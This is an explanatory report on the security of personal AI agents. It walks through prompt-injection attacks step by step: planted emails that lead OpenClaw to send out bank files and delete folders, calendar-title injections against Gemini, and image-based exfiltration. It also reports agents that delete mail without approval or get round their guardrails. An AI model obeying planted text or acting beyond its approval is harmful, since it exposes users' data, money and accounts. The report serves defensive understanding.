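# Security of personal AI agents: how they are compromised, what follows, and who is responsible

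## What is a personal AI agent, and what does its user hand over?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person through accounts, apps or devices that the person has connected to it. It can answer questions and draft text as a chatbot does, but it can also send the email, fill in the form or make the purchase. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of a message from a coworker. A chatbot would help word a reply, while an agent could in theory receive the message, work out what its user might want to say and send the answer on its own.

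Personal AI agents reached the general public in 2026. OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own machines, became popular at the start of the year, and in September Meta released Muse and OpenAI released agents called dots. To be of much use, an agent needs access to its user's mailboxes, calendars, files and payment methods. Anyone who takes control of the agent gains much of that access.

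### The working loop and its parts

Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* repeats a story from OpenAI's launch material about a tester who forgot to bill a publication for an article. The tester's dot noticed the omission, prepared an invoice and sent it after the tester approved it. Engadget gives only this outline, but an agent would take steps like these. It starts with a goal, such as keeping the user's billing up to date. It searches the mailbox and reads the messages it finds. If there is an accepted article but no invoice, it chooses a tool that creates documents, fills in the amount and checks the finished file. Then it asks the user for permission, sends the email and reads the mail service's response, which may be a confirmation or an error that requires another attempt.

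The AI model in a personal agent cannot itself search a mailbox or send anything. OpenAI explains, in a description of its tools for software developers, that a model can only propose a command. A separate program has to run the command, return the result to the model and repeat the cycle until the task is complete. The model reads whatever the tools return, including text that strangers wrote, so an attacker can plant instructions there (an attack known as prompt injection). But every action passes through ordinary software, which can block a proposed action regardless of why the model proposed it.

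That surrounding software also contains the rules for when the agent must ask its user before acting. Each tool it runs is a single function, but some are very broad. According to The Decoder, the ChatGPT agent that OpenAI offered in 2025, a forerunner of dots, had a browser that worked with the page as a person sees it, a simpler text browser, a command line and direct links to other programs. A command line alone lets an agent do nearly anything a person could do by typing at that computer.

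A connector is software that lets the agent read or act in another service. OpenAI explains that when a user connects Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Drive, ChatGPT can reach the information a request needs, within the permissions of the user's Google account. In September, Engadget put the number of apps open to dots at more than 4,000. In December, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, though the two totals may not count the same things. An agent may still be able to use a service that has no connector. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) reports that Muse goes to a British retailer's website when the retailer offers no connector.

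Skills are add-ons that teach the agent a task. In OpenClaw, a skill is a folder with a file of instructions and often code, and anyone can write one. Memory is text that the software stores and shows to the model again in later sessions, so the user doesn't have to repeat a preference or an address. It can be hard to delete. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* found that the owner of a dot cannot delete individual memories and has to delete the whole dot to clear them.

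Credentials are anything that proves a right of access, such as passwords, the cookies that keep a browser signed in, and the keys and tokens that programs use in place of passwords. OpenAI says that the model in dots never sees the user's passwords, and Meta makes a similar claim for Muse. This protects against a password leaking into a message, but an agent that is already signed in to an account can act there without knowing the password.

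### Hosted, self-run and browser agents

Agents with the same parts can have them in very different places, and the location of the parts largely determines who can maintain them and who can find out afterwards what happened.

| Kind | Where it runs | Who updates it | Who can see its logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent (dots, Muse) | On the provider's servers | Mainly the provider | The provider; the user sees what the provider chooses to display |
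| Self-run agent (OpenClaw) | On a computer that the user owns or rents | The user | The user; the model's developer receives whatever text the agent sends to the model |
| Browser agent (Comet, Dia) | In a browser on the user's device, usually with the model elsewhere | The browser's maker issues updates and the device installs them | The user in part; the browser's maker, for whatever passes through its servers |

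OpenClaw is older than both Muse and dots. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025 as Warelay. After several other names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot, he settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. The user talks to it through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram, and it uses an outside model, such as Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's. It is open source and anyone can download it. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. Around the same time, one of the maintainers warned that people who could not use a command line should not run it. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, was easier to install, but users still had to turn on the sandbox, a walled-off area for running untrusted code.

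Muse is modelled on OpenClaw, according to Arab News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in US with app integration*, but runs entirely on Meta's machines. Meta launched it for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026, after delaying an April release to make it more secure. The basic version is free, and subscriptions for heavier use cost $20 and $100 a month. Muse launched in Canada on 18 September (Blake, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada*) and in the United Kingdom on 24 November. Each user gets a separate virtual computer in the cloud. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) that the user's information and logins stay on that computer, where no one else's Muse can reach them.

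OpenAI launched dots on 29 September for adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, with Enterprise customers in a beta test, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Pro plans start at $100 a month, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened dots to the European countries it had left out and to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. OpenAI has given no date for free accounts. CBS News also names Google's Gemini Spark, another hosted agent, among the competitors.

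A virtual computer of one's own separates a user from other customers, but it does not always separate the user's agents from each other. Grok Bot is a hosted product from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to xAI's guide *Use the computer and apps*, all the Bots on an account share one cloud computer, with the same files, browser cookies, signed-in sessions and command-line credentials. xAI advises users to keep off it anything that one of their Bots should not be able to use. Hosting also leaves some maintenance to the user, who can install the latest software on the cloud computer with a button in the settings.

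Browser agents are the older consumer form. Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Dia all appeared in 2025. They read pages, click and fill in forms inside a web browser, often one where the user is already signed in to a bank, a shop and an employer's systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index now lists Atlas as retired and covers how to remove it and what happens to saved browser data. Other entries describe a browser in the cloud and one built into the ChatGPT desktop app. People who keep a retired browser installed may no longer receive fixes for it.

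The three kinds also overlap. A dot can control its user's own PC if the user connects it, and OpenClaw 2.0 added shared sessions in the cloud. A user therefore can't work out which machine an attacker could reach from the product's label alone.

Logs deserve more attention than most buyers will give them, because in a dispute over a hosted agent the user depends on the provider for most of the evidence. The owner of a dot can open its cloud computer to watch it work, and in December OpenAI began adding a view of current and finished tasks, but the provider can see more. SiliconANGLE describes a tool in Muse, called Sentinel, that monitors everything leaving the user's virtual machine, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted ChatGPT memories for up to 30 days. A person who runs OpenClaw holds the evidence themselves, but it may be unreliable if an intruder has controlled the same computer.

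### What users connect

Meta invites people to connect Muse to email, calendars, payments, health and shopping apps, and smart-home devices. OpenAI has also been expanding what ChatGPT, the app through which people use their dots, can connect to. In October 2026 it let users in the United States without a paid plan link their financial accounts, and it added Apple's iCloud mail and calendar.

It is less certain how many people accept these invitations. Americans have downloaded Muse millions of times, according to The Paypers, but downloads do not show which accounts users then connected. In research by PYMNTS, 62% of American consumers expected to shop with an AI agent at least occasionally within two years, but this figure does not measure how many accounts people have already handed over.

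Connecting an email account to an agent can also expose accounts that the user chose not to connect, such as a bank account. Many websites send password reset links by email, so an agent that can read the mailbox can often get into other accounts. Connecting a browser gives the agent even broader access, because it includes every site where the user is still signed in.

What the user hands over also depends on whether the agent may only read or may also act. An agent that can read a calendar can reveal where its owner will be, and one that can also edit it can cancel a meeting and tell the other guests. An agent that can make payments has the power to spend the user's money, and products differ in how much they expose. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe that creates a digital card for agents to use, or through Shop Pay, which uses details the shopper has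 already saved. Plus subscribers in the United States can authorise a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. These payment methods do not determine whether a customer's bank will treat a payment by the agent as the customer's own.

In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz said that he would love an agent's help but did not trust any on the market with his email, bank details or health records. He was concerned that someone could take advantage of the agents, or that they could go beyond what their users had told them to do.

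### Who is involved, and three causes of harm

Several parties may contribute to an incident or suffer from it. The user chooses what to connect and approves actions. The provider supplies the agent. The model developer trains the model, and may be the same company as the provider, as with Muse and dots, or an unrelated one, as when someone runs OpenClaw on a DeepSeek model. Skill authors write the add-ons. Connected services such as Gmail, Stripe or an airline hold the accounts and decide what a program may do in them.

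The sixth party is third persons, who have not agreed to anything. They include everyone who has written to the user, because the agent can read their messages in the user's mailbox, and everyone the agent writes to. In February 2026, journalists found a profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents create profiles for people.

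What any of these parties owes depends a good deal on what went wrong. An agent is compromised when an attacker controls its actions, its credentials or its stored data. The attacker is at fault but usually can't be held to account, so the argument is over whose lapse let the attacker in.

An agent can cause harm without being attacked. In February 2026 a Meta researcher who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete, and to wait for her approval. It began deleting messages anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. By her account, the inbox was so large that the software had condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. An instruction given in conversation is part of the text the model processes,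 and it can be lost when that text is shortened. A rule in the surrounding software that blocked deletion until she pressed a button would have stayed in force.

Harm can also come from an agent that works as designed but does something nobody asked for. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents. He later discovered that it had opened a MoltMatch profile for him and was screening possible partners. A case involving Muse is closer to a security failure. According to an internal Meta post seen by Reuters and cited by Arab News, the agent got round its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos after it was asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party. In September OpenAI withheld a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within ...", according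 to one of the company's safety executives.

Real incidents can be hard to sort into these classes. Luo had given a loose instruction, and one could call the dating profile a clumsy interpretation of it. Another Meta employee's Muse delivered a message containing random bank balances, which might have looked to an outsider like the work of a thief. The Paypers understands that most of the faults Reuters reported came from a bug that Meta has since fixed, though this may not have been one of them. A user who finds a strange email in the sent folder usually cannot tell whether it came from an attacker, a fault or the agent's own initiative, and the provider often holds the logs that might show which.

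## Who attacks personal agents, and by which routes?

Knowing who might attack an agent, and how they could get in, makes it easier to work out whether an attacker sent a strange email. Security engineers write this down in advance in a threat model, which lists what is worth protecting, who might attack it, what each attacker can reach and which boundary would have to fail for an attack to succeed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 systems through which users give permissions to agents and found no stated threat model in six of them.

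### What is worth stealing or misusing

Private data is the obvious target. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong et al., 2026) includes email threads and calendar attendee lists among the things an agent has to protect. *Bounded Agents* (2026) deals with companies, but most of its list of things to protect also applies to a person at home. That list includes the agent's tools, its channels for sending messages, irreversible actions such as transfers and deletions, and the log of what the agent did, which an intruder may want to alter.

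Some attackers target an agent for reasons that have little to do with its user's secrets. Messages from the agent carry the user's name, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of a hijacked mail agent that sends phishing messages to the user's friends. An attacker can also make an agent more expensive to run. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a malicious skill made an agent use six to seven times as many tokens, the units of text that model developers charge for.

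### Who the attackers are

Mass fraudsters can attack agents without knowing who their victims are, by putting instructions on a web page or in a bulk email and waiting for agents to read them. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

It is less clear how much of this is already happening. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of the public web, for known patterns of prompt injection, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. According to SecurityWeek, the search found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance, along with some malicious attacks. But it couldn't find instructions in private email and would have missed new patterns, so it is weak evidence about what arrives in people's mailboxes.

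Credential thieves want passwords, cookies and keys that they can use or sell. They may target an agent only because it keeps so many of these in one place. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, found that OpenClaw often stores sensitive material, including keys, in unencrypted files.

People known to the user may have little technical skill, but they know the user's habits and may share a group chat with the agent. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) uses "untrusted-but-admitted" for anyone whose messages reach the agent through a channel the owner opened, including group chat members and contacts the owner does not much trust. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent accepted someone posing as its owner, and its workspace and administrator rights changed as a result. A partner or housemate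 who can pick up the user's unlocked phone may not need to fool the agent. *Sleeper Channels* assumes an attacker without physical access, so it does not cover this case.

Targeted attackers choose a specific victim, such as a journalist, an executive or someone with a lot of cryptocurrency. They can study the person's contacts, write a convincing email and try again if it fails. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. A fraudster with many other possible victims has less reason to keep trying. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, and the targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. These results don't show how often criminals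 succeed.

### Six routes

These attackers have six main ways to reach an agent or the access it holds.

| Route | Boundary that fails | Who can see it | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Between the user's instructions and other people's text | Whoever holds the logs: the provider for a hosted agent, the user for a self-run one | Nobody completely. Providers can restrict what the agent does after reading, and users can restrict what it reads |
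| Malicious skills or connectors | Between the agent and software from outside | The marketplace, and anyone who inspects the code. Most users see only a description | The marketplace can remove the add-on. The user may also have to uninstall it |
| Flaws in the agent software | Between the agent's controls and the network | The software's developers and outside researchers | The provider or project issues a fix. On a self-run agent, the user must install it |
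| Stolen credentials | Between an account and anyone without the right to use it | The connected service, and the user if the service displays recent access | The service or the user, by cancelling the credential |
| Takeover of the user's account or device | Between the user and someone posing as the user | The user, the account's operator and sometimes the device's security software | Mainly the user, with the sign-in protections that the provider and device maker offer |
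| A breach at the provider | Between the provider's systems and an intruder or dishonest employee | The provider. Users usually depend on it to tell them | The provider. Users can only disconnect their accounts |

Mass fraudsters will mostly use planted text and malicious skills, because both can reach many agents with little effort. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub. Someone who knows the user is more likely to try the user's phone or a shared chat, while a targeted attacker may combine several routes. A flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, shows how one route can lead to another. Ying and colleagues report that when a victim clicked a malicious link, the victim's browser sent OpenClaw's access token to the attacker, who could then use it to run commands on the victim's computer.

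Researchers have paid the least attention to the last two rows of the table. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, consider attackers who plant outside content, attackers who tamper with plugins, and malicious customers who share a system with their victims. But they exclude breaches of the computers running the model, which they assume are trustworthy. *aiAuthZ* (2026) excludes the model's behaviour on the provider's side, and *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) excludes compromise of the user's phone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to covering these rows, since its adversaries include insiders with elevated authority and anyone using a legitimate user's credentials.

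Each of these exclusions is reasonable in a paper that tests one defence, but together they leave little analysis of two routes that matter a great deal to people with hosted agents. An intruder at a provider might reach thousands of users at once, and none of those users could have prevented it.

### The confused deputy

An attacker who plants text for an agent to read doesn't need to steal access, because the agent already has it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case of this problem that occurred about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

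Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to the directory that held the statistics file. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

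Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to keep them apart. He rejected giving the compiler a list of file names to refuse, because customers sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories and somebody would have had to update the list for each new sensitive file. He preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing records would not have had a capability for them. Hardy left it to the reader to show that ordinary access lists cannot solve the problem. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally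 different.

A personal agent is the same kind of deputy. The user gives it permission to send mail, but the request to send a particular message may come from a stranger's email. The mail service receives a valid credential either way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised.

The agent's case is harder than the compiler's because the compiler received the file name as a separate input, whereas a model receives its user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text. No mechanism exists to mark which parts of that sequence carry more privilege, according to a passage Willison quoted in October 2025. Capabilities alone therefore don't solve the problem, since planted text could lead the model to use the wrong one. They help when the surrounding software makes them narrow.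 If a user asks for a reply to Anna, the software could issue a permission that works only for Anna's address. Planted text might still change the message's contents, but it could not redirect the message to anyone else.

### The lethal trifecta

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In Willison's example, an email asks the assistant to forward the user's password reset messages to an attacker and then delete them from the inbox. A mail connector alone can provide all three.

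An agent can leak data even if it has no tool for sending messages. If it can load an image from a website, or show a link that the user clicks, the request for the image or page can carry stolen data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which this kind of attack worked. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that leaked the data. But a vendor can't do this for someone who combines tools from several sources.

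Each of the three conditions is worth removing, but some harms remain in every case.

An attacker who cannot get data out can still do damage. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that the Google researchers found web pages telling AI assistants to delete every file on the user's computer. The researchers thought these simple attempts were unlikely to succeed. A hijacked agent could also cancel meetings or alter documents. Such attacks bring in little money, so they would suit a prankster or an angry former partner better than a fraudster.

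Even an agent with no private data to leak can publish something under the user's name, waste paid computing time or give the user a false answer.

Keeping out untrusted content blocks prompt injection, but this is difficult in a mailbox. Meta suggests, among other measures, letting a mail agent process messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. An attacker who has taken over a friend's account would still get through. Keeping out untrusted content also doesn't help against stolen credentials or a breach at the provider, because neither depends on what the agent reads. It would not have stopped the Meta researcher's OpenClaw agent from deleting her email, since no attacker was involved.

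Meta's Rule of Two says that an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can change something or communicate externally. The third property differs from the third condition of the trifecta. Willison welcomed the change in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because the trifecta covers only data theft. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other protections and cautions that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

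Applying the rule to each session separately leaves a gap when the agent keeps memory between sessions. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes how hidden text on a web page can become a stored "fact" that an agent retrieves weeks later during an unrelated task. The agent might browse the web on Monday with no access to private data, then answer private mail on Friday without opening any outside pages. Both sessions would appear to satisfy the rule, but the text planted on Monday would still be in memory on Friday. To prevent this, the software would have to treat memory as untrusted input.

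### Layers of an agent

A May 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues instead sorts threats to OpenClaw by the part of the system where they act. The cognition layer covers threats to the agent's goals and memory, including drift from its instructions without any attacker. The execution layer covers misuse of legitimate tools, malicious skills, unexpected code, and failures that spread from one step to the next. The interaction layer covers stolen credentials, excessive permissions, insecure messages between agents, and users who approve requests out of habit.

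This is more useful than the trifecta to a developer deciding where to put defences, and it includes problems the trifecta leaves out, such as software flaws and careless approval. However, the layers overlap. A planted instruction falls under cognition when it changes the agent's goal and under execution when it makes the agent run a command. The survey also places the exploitation of users' trust under cognition in its overview but under interaction in its detailed discussion.

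The survey also has no category for a breach at the provider or a takeover of the user's account. This omission is understandable for software that people run themselves, but it makes the scheme less suitable for Muse or dots. The layers also don't show someone deciding whether to connect a bank account how dangerous their particular combination of permissions is. The trifecta is a quick way to judge that, at least for data theft. The confused deputy explains why valid permissions don't prevent a hijacking, but it doesn't apply to a thief who uses a stolen token directly.

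Some attacks fit these schemes badly. In August 2026 Willison discussed an attack on a coding agent whose safety filter allowed a malware process to start and then blocked the command meant to stop it. He agreed with a reader that the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website, and called this a "confused environment" attack. The survey might count it as unexpected code execution, but it fits badly in the trifecta, where untrusted content is dangerous because the model may obey it.

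### A worked example

Suppose someone connects an agent to their mail and calendar, and later adds a browser and a payment card. The agent scores one point for each part of the trifecta it has. The last column shows what the agent can change, which is not part of the trifecta.

| What the agent can do | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | Score | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
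| Read mail and calendar | Yes | Yes, from anyone who sends an email or invitation | No, provided the app blocks outside images and links | 2 | Only its own memory |
| Also send mail and edit the calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Messages and meetings |
| Also use a signed-in browser | Yes, including data on those sites | Yes, from any page it visits | Yes, including web forms | 3 | Any account that is signed in |
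| Also pay by card | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | The user's money |

The score reaches its maximum before the user adds the browser or the card, so it can identify a dangerous combination but can't measure how much more dangerous these additions make it. If the agent has only mail and a calendar, an attacker must be able to send the user a message. Once the agent has a browser, anyone whose page it visits can reach it without knowing who the user is, which makes the user an easier target for mass fraud.

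An attacker who manipulates an agent with access to a payment card can take money directly. In CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, Heng Chuansong of the security firm Cloudsine describes a test in a simulated bank, where hidden text in an invoice led an agent to redirect funds. The system had not seemed especially vulnerable beforehand. This was a single test, but it involved an ordinary task that people may well give to an agent. A spending limit in the user's instructions would be weak protection because a prompt injection can make an agent ignore an instruction such as not to spend more than $25, as CBS News explains. A limit that the card company enforces does not depend on the model following instructions.

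Giving an agent access to both email and a payment card is also more dangerous than the score suggests. If a shop emails a code to confirm a purchase, an agent that can read the mailbox can confirm its own purchase. *Approve What, Exactly?* therefore assumes that a hijacked agent can impersonate its owner and answer verification questions on any channel it can reach. The confirmation would have to go somewhere the agent can't reach, such as an app on a phone that the user hasn't connected to the agent.

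The user could lower the score again by splitting the work between two agents. A mail agent could draft replies but send them only after the user has read them. The other agent could browse without saved sign-ins or private files, and the user could approve each payment. The two agents would need separate memories and computers, which rules out using two of xAI's Grok Bots on the same account.

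## How does a hidden instruction take over an agent?

Splitting the work between two agents limits what planted text can do. But the mail agent still has to read that text, and may follow it because of how language models process what they read.

### One sequence of text

The model receives a single sequence of text containing the provider's rules, the earlier conversation, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned, including the stranger's email. The software divides this text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The stranger's email goes through the same calculation as the user's request.

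In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which explains this problem with the example of a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The program handles the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the recruiter's program directly.

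Developers' software labels which parts of the model's input came from the user and which came from a web page or an email, and developers train the model to give priority to the user. This makes the model more likely to summarise a planted command than to obey it, but it can still obey. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes the company's training of this kind and calls the task a "hard, open problem".

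An attacker can also imitate the labels. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that a researcher built a web page that copied the style of messages from Muse's own browsing tool. The page caused Muse to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta paid $90,000 for the finding, disclosed it in November 2026 and says it has fixed the weakness. Meta also says its detectors now recognise the original attack and 100 variations, but its disclosure included no independent check of that claim.

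Training a model to ignore every instruction in outside text would not help much, because users often want an agent to act on such text. Someone who asks an agent to deal with the morning's email expects it to notice that a colleague needs a file by noon. A thief can word a request the same way. OpenAI therefore advises users to make specific requests, because very broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model.

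### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Many programmers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless website might build a command by taking a fixed piece of SQL and inserting whatever name a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it. Attackers have used this trick for nearly 30 years to copy or alter entire databases.

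The remedy is called a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the name. The database determines the command's structure from the programmer's text alone and treats anything in the slot as a value. If a visitor types SQL into the form, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name. This protects against every input, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

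A language model has no such slot. The software can store an email separately, but it has to put the text into the model's sequence before the model can summarise it. Filters that look for known phrases are a poor substitute because an attacker can always reword an instruction. David C accepts that marking outside text can make an attack harder, but he warns customers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

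He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a variation on Hardy's "confused deputy". Tymshare could have fixed its compiler, but designers who use a language model can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage.

This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof. David C writes only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully solve the problem, and a future type of model might separate trusted text from untrusted text. He also worries that companies are rushing to add language models to their products, much as websites once adopted SQL. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. Better habits came only after a decade of break-ins. This time, companies may have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt afterwards.

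### The first demonstrations

When Willison named prompt injection in 2022, people mostly typed the attacks into a chatbot themselves to get round its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider could attack someone else's chatbot by leaving text where the chatbot would read it. They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and test applications they had built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and invisible text on that page could change the chatbot's behaviour.

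Researchers ran these tests when few people had an assistant that could act for them. But Greshake and colleagues predicted attacks on assistants that read email, look up personal data and send messages. They also expected that attackers would not need to script every step, because a model given only a goal might work out the steps itself.

### One email, step by step

A journalist's test three years later closely matched that prediction. In Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), Robert Triggs installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and gave it a throwaway Gmail account and some fake files. The agent used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which he ran on his gaming PC. Every five minutes, a scheduled job prompted the agent to find, read and summarise an unread email. The attack had five steps.

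1. An email arrives. Triggs sent it from an address the agent did not know, and it asked the agent to find some bank details and send them back. He had no need to hide the request, since nobody looked at the mailbox before the agent did. A list of approved senders could have kept the message away from the agent.
2. The scheduled job asks for a summary. The software fetched the email and added it to the model's sequence. Writing a summary does not require access to files or outgoing mail, so the software could have switched off both before the model read the message.
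3. The email changes the model's goal. The model stopped working on the summary and began to carry out the sender's request. Better training might have prevented this, or a separate detector might have recognised the attack.
4. The model calls a tool. It issued a command to list the Documents folder, and it then picked out a fake bank statement from several unrelated files. The software could have refused, because the job concerned only email.
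5. The data leaves. The model used the Gmail tool to send the statement to Triggs as an attachment, and he received it a minute or so after his own email. A rule that a person must approve messages to unknown addresses would have held it back.

Triggs had not told the agent his name, which file to choose or how to send a reply. The agent worked these out from a general request, as Greshake and colleagues had expected.

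Of the defences in these steps, only training and detectors depend on recognising the attack.

Triggs then emailed the agent a request to delete the whole Documents folder, supposedly to hide a birthday surprise from his wife, and the agent did so. When another email asked it to download and run a script to solve an unspecified IT problem, it did that too.

Triggs repeated the tests with other models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini also emailed the bank details and ran commands. GPT-5 nano read the financial documents but always asked for confirmation before going further, so he could not complete the attacks by email. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Flash refused to delete files or run scripts without confirmation. They searched for the financial documents, but he reached Google's usage limit before he could find out whether the models would send them. Even when nothing reached the attacker,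 OpenAI or Google received the contents of any files their hosted models had read.

This was one person's test on his own equipment, with cheap or small models, so it does not show how often such an attack would work. Triggs said that any model can be vulnerable, though some are more robust than others. He did not present the problem as a fault in OpenClaw that a patch could fix.

A public challenge with the same agent software had the opposite result. Willison (2026) reports that participants sent about 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent that ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and had written rules against obeying emails, and no one extracted its secret. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, the organiser cautions that most people made one-shot attempts and that an attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous.

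A similar attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, sent data out through an image request, so requiring approval for outgoing email would not have stopped it. In January, Willison (2026) described how a planted email made the assistant pass on the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. Superhuman allowed images from a Google web address that Google Forms also uses, so the request delivered the user's mail to the attacker's form. Willison credits Superhuman with treating the problem as urgent and issuing a fix.

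### Calendar invitations sent to Gemini

Planted text can also arrive in a calendar. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants, mainly by putting instructions in the titles of meeting invitations. They ran these tests only on their own accounts. They list Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro among the models behind the assistants.

The attacker needed to know the victim's email address. Depending on the victim's settings, the calendar could automatically add invitations from everyone or only from known senders. The stricter setting would not have blocked an attacker the victim knew, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend. The attack began when the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events and Gemini read the invitation's title.

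Google had tried to contain this kind of problem. Gemini had a main model, called the orchestrator, and separate agents for the calendar, home appliances and other services. Only the orchestrator could start another agent, and each agent did not share its working text. But the calendar agent had to return its answer to the orchestrator, and the answer included the invitation's title, so the planted instruction reached the one component that could start the others.

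Many of the titles also included an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user typed a common word such as "thanks", so the harmful action followed an ordinary message instead of coming directly after the calendar request.

The researchers used this method to make Gemini open an apartment's windows and switch on its lights and boiler. They also made it delete a calendar event and start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. In other attacks, Gemini opened a web page that revealed the user's approximate location and sent the titles of six meetings to a website that records incoming requests. A similar attack by email leaked the subject line of another message. The attacks that opened other apps, such as Zoom or a browser, worked only on Android.

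Nassi and colleagues list 14 attack scenarios and rate 73% of the threats as high risk or worse. The ratings combine the possible harm with how easy an attack is to attempt, including the equipment, skill and time it requires, but they do not measure how often an attack succeeds. The researchers also took some scenarios less far than others. For lasting disinformation, they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration, and they described a worm that could spread between mailboxes as an extension of their email attack.

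The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google replied that it had added more requests for confirmation, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions, and that all users had these protections before the research became public. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them working.

A hidden instruction in a calendar invitation can also take effect more than once. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that the invitation stays in the calendar, so the agent may follow the instruction whenever the user asks about events, though this is not guaranteed.

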